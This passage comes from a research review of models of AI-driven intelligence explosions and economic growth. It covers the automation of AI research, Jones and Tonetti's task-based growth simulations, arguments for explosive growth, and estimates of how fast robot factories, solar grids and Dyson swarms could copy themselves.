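He then drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values for all the inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 percent, only the capability condition in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome came from the rate of efficiency progress. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for that rate produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

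The result that efficiency matters more than capability depends heavily on METR's tasks being representative of research. Those tasks are mostly software and research tasks with measurable results. If choosing a research direction is hard for AI for reasons other than how long the task takes, the ability to complete longer tasks would automate less of the work than it does in the model. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and the possibility of AI that chooses research directions better than any person. It never reaches full automation. Because λ is constant, it also places no limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel.

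According to Chan and colleagues, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) shows that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could, in principle, cause explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Better chips help software research and better software helps chip research, so progress in each can make up for diminishing returns in the other. But hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction, and nobody has data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

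### Training time

Even fully automated researchers would have to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more. A new model can't contribute to research until its training is finished.

In Chan and colleagues' example, A doubles about every two weeks once progress is ten times as fast as today. A three-month training run would span at least six doublings, and its methods would be far out of date before it finished, so a company would want shorter runs. If training had become 1,000 times as efficient, the company could match an old three-month model in about two hours. A better model would take much longer, and shorter runs lower the limit that latency sets on how much training a model can get.

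Companies can also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though it is unclear how far this can go. Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence on how much the time needed for training would slow an intelligence explosion. They cite a theoretical paper on the time between rounds of research, *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord. If every round takes at least a fixed time, progress can't become infinite in finite time, although each round could still bring a large improvement.

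Data might become scarce too, because the supply of text on the internet is likely to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. Much AI research can also be checked this way, so it could advance faster than biology, where feedback often comes from slow and expensive experiments.

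### How strong the feedback is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Trammell and Whitfill, ask whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough to sustain an acceleration. They say this requires that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent, with the number of researchers and the computing power held fixed.

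Better algorithms affect that rate in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms would raise the rate by 0.6 percent through the first effect alone. Suppose it also makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that each percent of capability speeds up research by 0.6 percent. The second effect then adds 0.3 percent. The total of 0.9 percent is less than the 1 percent improvement in algorithms, so progress would slow down unless people supplied more researchers or chips.

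Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents were introduced. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on how much faster engineers report working. It suggests that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the gain per point has been rising.

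Chan and colleagues accept this assessment and say that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They cite Anthropic's report that AI did 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, but stress that the evidence is preliminary. They define an explosion as years of progress happening in months or less, which is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues' definition, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time.

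These conclusions are compatible with Tadepalli's 49 percent because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback today, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if recent trends continued. Neither calculation includes a limit on parallel research.

An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become very good at improving algorithms, or at scoring well on research benchmarks, without improving much at other valuable work. It could even get better at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, which would weaken the feedback.

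### Measuring the ceiling

Trammell proposes measuring how many AI researchers can work at once by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period. His example is NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training a language model, which programmers compete to make faster. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or hold each other up. They could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how much that size increases.

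A good experiment would have to separate the effects of crowding and of ideas getting harder to find. If 1,000 agents make less than ten times as much progress as 100, they may have duplicated work, or they may have used up the easy improvements sooner. To separate these effects, experimenters could compare how long each group takes to reach the same training speed. They would also have to give every agent its own chips for tests. If a larger group shared the same chips, the result would show the effect of scarce computing power instead.

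Existing experiments with teams of agents don't come close to this. Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine, and the hundred agents in Silo-Bench solved problems with known answers. Trammell wrote in July 2026 that hardly anyone had studied the question.

Trammell's full paper suggests checking whether the competition's past improvements to NanoGPT work independently of one another. If they do, different people could have found them at the same time. If some work only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find those in sequence. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes that every record comes with full documentation, which would make such a check practical. METR (2026) has already sorted the records by how much expertise they required and where the idea came from. Some records came from only importing an existing library or adjusting a setting, while others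 came from new methods, such as the Muon optimizer, which updates a model's parameters. This classification doesn't show which improvements depended on which, and someone might have thought of even an independent improvement only after seeing earlier results.

The same records include contributions by AI agents. METR cautions that these are difficult to compare with the human effort involved, and that people mostly report successes. A test of Trammell's idea would also have to count failed and duplicated attempts.

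NanoGPT may also make research look easier to divide among agents than it is at the largest scale. A NanoGPT training run takes minutes, so agents can try an idea, see the result and try another many times a day. If each test took weeks, they would get far fewer rounds, and a thousand agents might spend most of their time waiting for the same result.

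## The whole economy: growth when some tasks stay slow

Even if automated research compressed years of AI progress into months, the economy might not speed up nearly as much, because most of what people buy also depends on builders, nurses, drivers, farmland and power plants. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

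Economists who expect slow effects emphasize weak links, which are essential tasks whose low output limits total output, however much the other tasks improve. They also point out that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones observes that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about his essay, suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent.

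### From O-rings to the whole economy

The economist Michael Kremer named his O-ring theory (1993) after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his theory, a mistake in any one task can ruin the whole product, so the product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. If ten workers each do their task at 90 percent quality, the product keeps only 35 percent of its possible value. Making one worker perfect raises this to 39 percent, and making nine perfect raises it to 90 percent. Perfecting the last worker then adds 10 points, compared with 4 for the first, because everyone else's work is better.

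Many jobs also combine tasks that depend on each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Charles Jones's explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. He thinks automating three-quarters of a job's tasks can raise pay, while automating all of them lowers it.

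In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI, drawing on William Baumol's "cost disease". Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did 200 years ago, but musicians' pay has to rise with pay elsewhere, or they will leave for other work. Spending therefore shifts toward the tasks that improve slowly. Automation raises machines' share of income by giving them more tasks, but it also lowers that share by making each of those tasks cheaper. If the two effects balance, the economy can grow steadily even when machines do almost everything. Aghion and his coauthors also showed that growth could explode if AI automated all production and all research.

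### What infinite productivity would be worth

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have turned this idea into numbers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If Y is total output and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks, the relation between them is

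1/Y^ε = a₁/Y₁^ε + a₂/Y₂^ε + …, where ε = (1 − σ)/σ

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on measure each task's importance. When σ is below 1, ε is positive, so a task with very little output adds a large term to the right side of the equation and keeps Y low. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total spending.

Suppose the tasks with a combined share s become infinitely productive. Their terms fall to zero, and the sum shrinks to 1 − s times its old size. Solving for Y shows that output is multiplied by

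(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law for an infinitely fast improvement.

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider mental work, which they estimate accounts for a third of output. With σ at 0.3, making it infinitely productive would raise output by 19 percent (their March 2026 draft has 18 percent).

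These gains are small partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. As in Benjamin Jones's calculation for research, moving the freed resources to the remaining tasks adds to the gain. If all these resources could move and were equally useful there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The last column of the table includes this factor.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ | Other tasks unchanged | All freed resources move |
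|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 0.5 | 2% gain | 4% gain |
| Mental work, a third of output | 0.3 | 19% gain | 78% gain |
| 95% of equally weighted tasks | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The actual figure would fall between those in the last two columns. It would start closer to the first of the two because people would need years to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician. Even the larger figures are finite.

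The choice of σ matters as much. For mental work, with other tasks unchanged, output rises 50 percent if σ is 0.5, more than triples if σ is 0.75, and becomes infinite if σ is 1. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 mainly because of research on how easily machines replace workers. One review of many such studies supports an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent studies give values from 0.4 to 0.7. All these estimates should be higher than σ, because they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. Charles Jones's published essay seems to use a lower value. According to Conversable Economist, it puts the gain from automating half of all inputs at 19 percent, which is what the formula gives when σ is 0.2.

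Spending on computers also supports a σ below 1. If tasks could easily replace one another, companies would have shifted more and more spending toward computing as it became cheaper. The share of income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent. This does not show that σ would stay the same if machines could do most mental work, a situation that no past data cover.

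### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how automation had contributed to past growth. In their model, either people or machines can do a given task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. Most of the benefit comes after the switch, because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

The estimate required knowing what share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade. No official statistics record this, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated each one over time. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Machine productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster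 than workers' own productivity. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half what those answers imply, the minimum advantage of machines over workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results.

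The simulations add a feedback loop in which more output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. Research becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. In the terms used for AI research, the returns to research effort are about one-third, far below most estimates for AI software. One simulation continues the pattern of private business since 1950, while the other assumes machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

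| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over workers | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year, at first | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | above 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | explosive growth, but not for at least 75 years | infinite income before 2060 |

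In the slower simulation, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would have been with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti consider the two simulations extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of them. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones revised the 2.5 percent up to 2.6 percent and the nearly 10 percent in 2040 up to 13 percent.

As in the models of an intelligence explosion, the infinite result only shows where the model's assumptions fail. They may fail here because the economy runs short of land or energy, which the model leaves out.

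### Why very different endings look alike for decades

Each simulation has three versions, which differ in what happens to the last few tasks. In one, machines eventually do every task, and growth explodes. In another, people always have to do 3 percent of tasks. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. In the intermediate version, the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

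If automation follows past patterns, the three versions are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. People still did about 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, that share would take roughly 109 years to fall to 3 percent. At 4 percent a year, it would take roughly 46 years. The share reaches 3 percent sooner in the simulations because the rate rises over time. Until it does, people in all three versions still do many other tasks, which limit output whether or not machines could ever do the last 3 percent.

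Growth figures from the 2030s would therefore be of little use for predicting the long-run outcome, because an economy heading for a permanent limit and one heading for explosive growth could both be growing at slightly over 2 percent.

For the version in which human tasks shrink toward zero, Jones and Tonetti derive a test of whether growth eventually explodes. It does so if a number Φ is above 1, where approximately

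Φ = (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly improvement in workers' own productivity, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate. With h at 0.5 percent, σ at 0.3 and g at 3 percent, Φ is about 2 at the computer industry's rate of automation and just below 1 at private business's rate. The dividing line, Φ = 1, is at an automation rate of 1.75 percent a year. ChatGPT's estimate was 1.7 percent, which is far too uncertain to show which side of the line the economy is on.

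This uncertainty makes little difference for the next few decades, because growth changes slowly whether or not it ends in an explosion. In the more exact calculation, Φ is 0.95 for private business, and growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year without exploding. Even when Φ is 2, the simulated explosion takes about 40 years.

### What the historical record may miss

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey argues that a model calibrated on the past leaves out most of what AI optimists consider new. He was writing about Jones and Tonetti's January draft, which put output in 2040 only 4 percent above its trend. He points out that their model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task at once. Real companies would direct research at whichever tasks were holding them back, because those improvements would be worth the most.

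Companies already had this incentive during the decades the model is based on. High wages have long encouraged inventors to look for ways to save labor, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their work. AI would have to make this targeted research much more productive than it was. Coey expects this because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments, but he describes the evidence as anecdotal.

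He also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input, whose number could grow much faster than the human population. The model's machines already include software, and companies can build more of them, so digital workers would change the forecast mainly if one system could learn many tasks at once. Companies would then automate whole groups of tasks together, rather than gradually as they have in the past.

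Coey also objects that the model has either a person or a machine do each task, so a computer never makes anyone better at a task that people still do. If AI could help nurses and electricians do their work, the slowest tasks would speed up without full automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI assistance doubled people's productivity at the remaining tasks over 20 years, the rate would be 3.5 percent a year for that period.

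Coey's broader complaint is that AI may change numbers that the model treats as fixed. He mentions the two that describe research, but σ could change too. It reflects how companies currently organize work, and if AI made reorganizing easier, they might find more ways to make up for a scarce task. Coey admits that building a model with such changes is much harder than suggesting them. The faster simulation in the March draft partly addresses his complaint by showing what happens if automation departs from past trends, but it keeps σ at 0.3 and still has only one stock of ideas.

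New methods can also make a task unnecessary. Jones and Tonetti allow new ways of doing a task but not fewer tasks. Their example is tilling soil, which farmers did by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with tractors guided by satellite. Yet many farmers now plant seeds directly through the remains of the previous crop, without tilling. The model could represent this by making the productivity of tilling infinite. The historical data could easily miss it, because the instructions to ChatGPT for the car industry covered only tasks that existed both in 1950 and today. That excludes tasks that companies had eliminated. It also excludes new ones, such as protecting computers from attack, and in an economy of weak links, every new essential task lowers output. The two omissions have opposite effects, and nobody has measured which is larger.

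A July 2026 essay on the blog Bayesian Investor objects more directly. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, based on a forecast that robots will match typical people at general physical work around 2030. According to the essay, the slower simulation implies that this won't happen until the 2040s or later. The essay argues that AI changed about a decade ago, when researchers moved from systems built for single tasks to systems whose learning carries over to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect.

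The essay also overstates its case when it claims that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. σ would still determine how far a shortage of energy or metals held back everything else. But an economy can build more power plants much faster than it can raise and train more people.

Much of the disagreement therefore concerns robots. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep doing for several decades, including comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The main evidence for this forecast is AI's rapid improvement on METR's tests and similar ones, which mostly measure work on a computer. The essay asserts that the trend extends to physical work but does not show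 it.

One reason to doubt this is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, are often the hardest to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) gives an example in which physical tasks need ten million times as much computation as mental ones. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, machines take over the mental tasks after about 12 years and the physical tasks after about 92. The numbers are rough, and the 92-year estimate is very sensitive to them. If computing power doubled every year, it would fall to 27 years.

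Bayesian Investor adds that some tasks could remain human without slowing the expansion of industry. A company can build robots and power plants without automating kindergartens. But the economy's total output also includes services such as child care, nursing and live music. If factories multiplied while child care stayed the same, manufactured goods would become very cheap and spending would shift toward child care. Industrial capacity could then grow explosively while total output, measured by what people pay for, grew much more slowly.

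### The argument for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, examined the case for a much faster takeoff in a 2023 paper, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They defined explosive growth as 30 percent a year, about ten times the historical rate and enough to double the world economy every 2.6 years. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes enough of their argument to reconstruct it.

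If AI can do all human work, companies can produce more workers the way they produce more machines. Suppose that doubling the number of machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^α, where α is below 1 because something else, such as land, does not double. Some of the AI workers do research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues estimate that doubling research effort in the whole economy eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Together the two effects multiply output by 2^(α + 0.32).

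If α is exactly 0.68, this comes to 1.60 times 1.25, so output doubles whenever the inputs do. If α is higher, output more than doubles, the economy can build even more machines and AI workers, and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu considered α above 0.68 a conservative assumption and concluded that explosive growth was hard to avoid in such models.

Jones and Tonetti cite the same study by Bloom and his colleagues for their assumption about research, so they don't disagree much with Erdil and Besiroglu about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both pairs also find that growth can explode once machines do everything. But Erdil and Besiroglu start from AI that can replace people broadly, while in Jones and Tonetti's simulations AI takes decades to reach that point.

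Erdil and Besiroglu then examined nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and the possibility that automation will be slow. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They thought the main open questions were how strictly governments would regulate, how severe physical bottlenecks would be, how much superhuman abilities would be worth, and how quickly automation could happen.

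They later helped develop *GATE* (2025), an interactive model of AI's effects on the economy in which users can change assumptions like these. In the April 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away", they still expected explosive growth, but more from automation across the economy than from an explosion in AI research.

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the estimate of 0.32 comes from past research and would probably fall toward zero if the number of researchers grew enormously. That would require α to be closer to 1. The foundation also warns that what is true of one company may not be true of an economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but people eventually get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza don't necessarily help with making hamburgers. This second argument is weaker against the 0.32,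 because Bloom and his colleagues estimated it for the whole American economy.

The reply's other main objection is that someone has to buy what the machines make. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. That could eventually limit growth, but companies also buy from each other, and building factories, mines and power plants can absorb much of the output before then. According to the reply, AI could speed up growth dramatically for a time, but a sustained 30 percent a year is very hard to imagine.

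### How quickly people put AI to use

None of these calculations shows how long companies and public institutions would take to adopt systems that already work. Earlier technologies spread slowly. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the American economy until 1920. Electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households.

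Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, centered their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" on this. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. The later stages take time because organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big gains came when they rearranged whole factories around many small motors.

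Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers examined it in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already recognized the problem. Hospitals have good reasons to test such systems for a long time before trusting them. Self-driving cars have also been slow to spread. Charles Jones points out that driverless cars crossed a desert in a 2005 race, more than 20 years ago.

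A slow sector can hold back the rest of the economy if its work is essential. Health care accounts for about 18 percent of American spending. If everything else became infinitely productive while health care output stayed the same, the formula with σ at 0.3 implies that total output would only double.

AI could shorten part of this delay. Electrification required new wiring and new buildings, whereas a company can start using an AI system over the internet in a day. The system could also help reorganize the work. Safety testing is harder to speed up. Engineers can simulate millions of kilometers of driving, but someone still has to check that the simulation resembles real roads. In medicine, a rare side effect may take years to appear in patients. Governments could allow wider use before all that evidence exists, but this would expose more people to faults that longer testing might have found.

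## Robot factories, Dyson swarms and the fastest progress thought possible

A Dyson swarm would be a group of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and catch much of its light. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times the power people use today. Some forecasters expect projects on this scale within a few years of AI taking over AI research. Ajeya Cotra allowed a year or two for near-light-speed spacecraft and molecular nanotechnology.

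Epoch AI wants researchers to test such claims by starting from one precisely defined technology, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machines they control, and then estimating how long the work would take. In July 2026 the group knew of only one public example, Damon Binder's estimate of how fast solar power could grow. Older studies of Dyson swarms and interstellar probes mostly assume full automation.

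### Designing what nobody can build yet

These studies are examples of exploratory engineering. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe this as working out which techniques known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly achieve. They admit that it is much easier to work out what physics allows than what engineers could plausibly achieve.

The method has had some successes. Besides Tsiolkovsky's rockets, Epoch AI cites the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed relaying radio, television and telephone signals around the world through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator, about 19 years before the first such satellite. Clarke got the orbits right but pictured stations with crews, partly because someone would have to replace the vacuum tubes. Transistors, which are more reliable, removed that need. His plan was too pessimistic because he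 didn't foresee an invention, but a plan can also be too optimistic if it overlooks an obstacle.

### Robots that build robots

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical production to speed up in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and eventually very small machines take over production. They estimate that in the second stage, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year, using present physical technology run by plentiful AI.

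They reach this figure in two ways. American manufacturers' annual output is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so if they made only more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. The other method compares the cost of a humanoid robot with the wages of the worker it replaces. This gives a doubling time of about five months, or about a year after corrections. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

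Neither ratio alone accounts for robots wearing out. Suppose the number of robots would double every year if none wore out. If 29 percent wore out each year, doubling would take two years, and if half did, the number would not grow.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee emphasizes this problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra. He argues that a robot is not worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He also describes a company whose simple delivery robots worked well on a university campus. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still far from common. Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is their control, which better AI would fix.

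Lee and Cotra also disagree about supplies. Lee argues that if a chip factory needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines cannot. He adds that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, restarting the factories could take decades, because much of what the workers know is not in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on that knowledge, and that a very capable AI could recover much of it by trial and error.

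Cotra thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand its own population without people. Lee gives this less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about when robot production can start doubling, and they are closer on how fast it would then grow. Once a robot is as capable as a person, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion of them. Going from the present output of about 10,000 robots a year to 100 million takes 13 doublings, so his range is close to what yearly doubling would give.

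*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) deals with supplies more systematically. Binder combines government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 with figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out (the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the method). He then replaces the workers with robots and computer chips and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to people instead, it would double every 20 months.

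This is the growth rate of an economy whose industries are already the right sizes relative to one another. The present economy, by contrast, has many restaurants and few robot factories. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. The simulation assumes that a planner allocates each industry's output, so it leaves out the mistakes separate companies would make in guessing what the others will need.

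Binder argues that tasks machines can't do would matter less than people think. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when 5 percent of a job cannot be divided. Growth on this scale would require people to learn the remaining task, which is easier if the task is carrying boxes than if it is repairing chip-making equipment. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, fairly objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

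### A power grid that doubles in weeks

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about how fast an energy system could copy itself if engineers designed it for that purpose. Today's large solar installations take about a year to produce the energy needed to make their own replacements, largely because manufacturers build panels to survive decades outdoors.

Binder's solar panel is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimeter thick, similar to the sheets farmers spread over fields, with two extremely thin layers that absorb light. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground, where it would last one year. The whole system, including batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 km long, would take about 10 days to generate as much energy as it took to make its materials.

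The factories that make the panels also take energy to build, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has to repay it. If g is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give

10.4g + 154g² = 1

where the first term represents the grid and the second the factories. The solution is 5.4 percent a day, which doubles the grid every 13 days. Allowing for construction time raises this to 16 days, and adding up to 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain raises it to about a month. Factories as heavy as today's would have a similar effect, with a doubling time of 32 days even before any delays.

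These figures therefore hold even under quite pessimistic assumptions about transport, but they are less informative about failure. The catalyst in Binder's batteries has to last a year, but laboratories have tested it for only hundreds of hours. He has a substitute that lowers the batteries' efficiency from about 55 to 50 percent, so this problem would matter little. An unexpected fault could be much worse. If it took six months to appear, a grid that doubled every 16 days would by then contain about 2,700 times as many panels as at the start, nearly all with the same fault. Oxide's control processors, which stopped after several months in a customer's rack, had a fault of this kind.

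The system is also tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. To keep delays short, Binder places the factories close together and has materials arrive just as they are needed, so a stoppage at one plant would soon reach the others.

Raw materials would become scarce after a few doublings. The world now uses about 18 terawatts. Binder estimates that known reserves of iodine and cesium would run out before his system reached 100 terawatts, and reserves of tin and nickel at around 500. Seawater contains more iodine, and a different panel could avoid cesium. At 6,000 terawatts, the panels would cover all the land on Earth. That is about eight doublings from today's level, which would take four and a half months at 16 days each. Further growth would need a design suited to space.

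The rest of the economy might not keep up either. Binder calculates that an automated economy could double in about seven months with existing production methods and factories running nearly nonstop. Completely free energy would shorten that only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He expects better methods to speed up mining and smelting too. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose long supply chains are harder to analyze from basic physics.

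Some organisms copy themselves faster. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which Davidson and Hadshar take as evidence that small machines might eventually do the same. Epoch AI agrees that such cases prove physical things can double quickly but considers them weak evidence about AI. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Nanotechnology that had to do these things would face much the same constraints as his grid. If it could do all its work locally, he can't rule out doubling in several days.

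### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg describe a way to build a Dyson swarm from the planet Mercury. Automated mines would throw material into space, where factories would turn it into thin mirrors and generators. These would beam energy back to Mercury to power more mining. The plan begins with one square kilometer of solar panels and ends 31 years later, when nothing is left of the planet. The mines would remove most of Mercury's mass in the last four years.

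They make five main assumptions:

- A third of the sunlight that reaches a collector arrives at Mercury as usable energy.
- The first square kilometer of panels is already working.
- A tenth of the energy lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes to processing or waste.
- Half the material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning material into a working collector takes five years.

The last assumption largely determines the result. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the plan uses 90 megajoules for each kilogram lifted and 180 for each kilogram of collector. A square meter of collector has a mass of 3.9 kg and delivers about 3,000 watts, so it collects the energy used to lift its material in less than three days. Factories and spacecraft, rather than energy, therefore limit the project for nearly all of the five years. A rough version of the same calculation gives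 a total of about ten years if processing takes one year, and nearly 60 if it takes ten.

Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years as a cautious figure, since Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days. They write that the details matter little because exponential growth soon overwhelms them. This is true for their argument, which only requires that a civilization could finish within a few centuries. But a forecast of what AI could do in two years depends almost entirely on those details.

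Heat could matter a great deal. Lifting Mercury's material takes an average of 5.5 megajoules per kilogram, which is one-tenth of the energy used, so the other nine-tenths comes to about 49 megajoules per kilogram. If all of this became heat on the planet, it would be several times what it takes to boil a kilogram of iron. Most of the processing would have to happen off the planet, with enough surface to radiate the heat away. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about cooling the core but do not include it in their timetable.

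They also include no failure rate for the collectors. This makes little difference during construction, because most of the swarm is only a few years old. Afterward, if each collector lasted 30 years, factories would have to replace an area nearly three million times the Earth's surface every year. Coordination looks easier, since each collector can follow its own orbit and needs only occasional corrections to avoid its neighbors. It can make these corrections locally, without waiting the 13 minutes or so that a signal takes to cross a swarm of this size and return.

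Another study, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), estimates that construction would take about fifty years and that the project would become mostly self-reliant after about a decade. The satellites would be simple mirrors. The complicated equipment would stay on or near planets, where engineers could repair it more easily and improve it without replacing the swarm.

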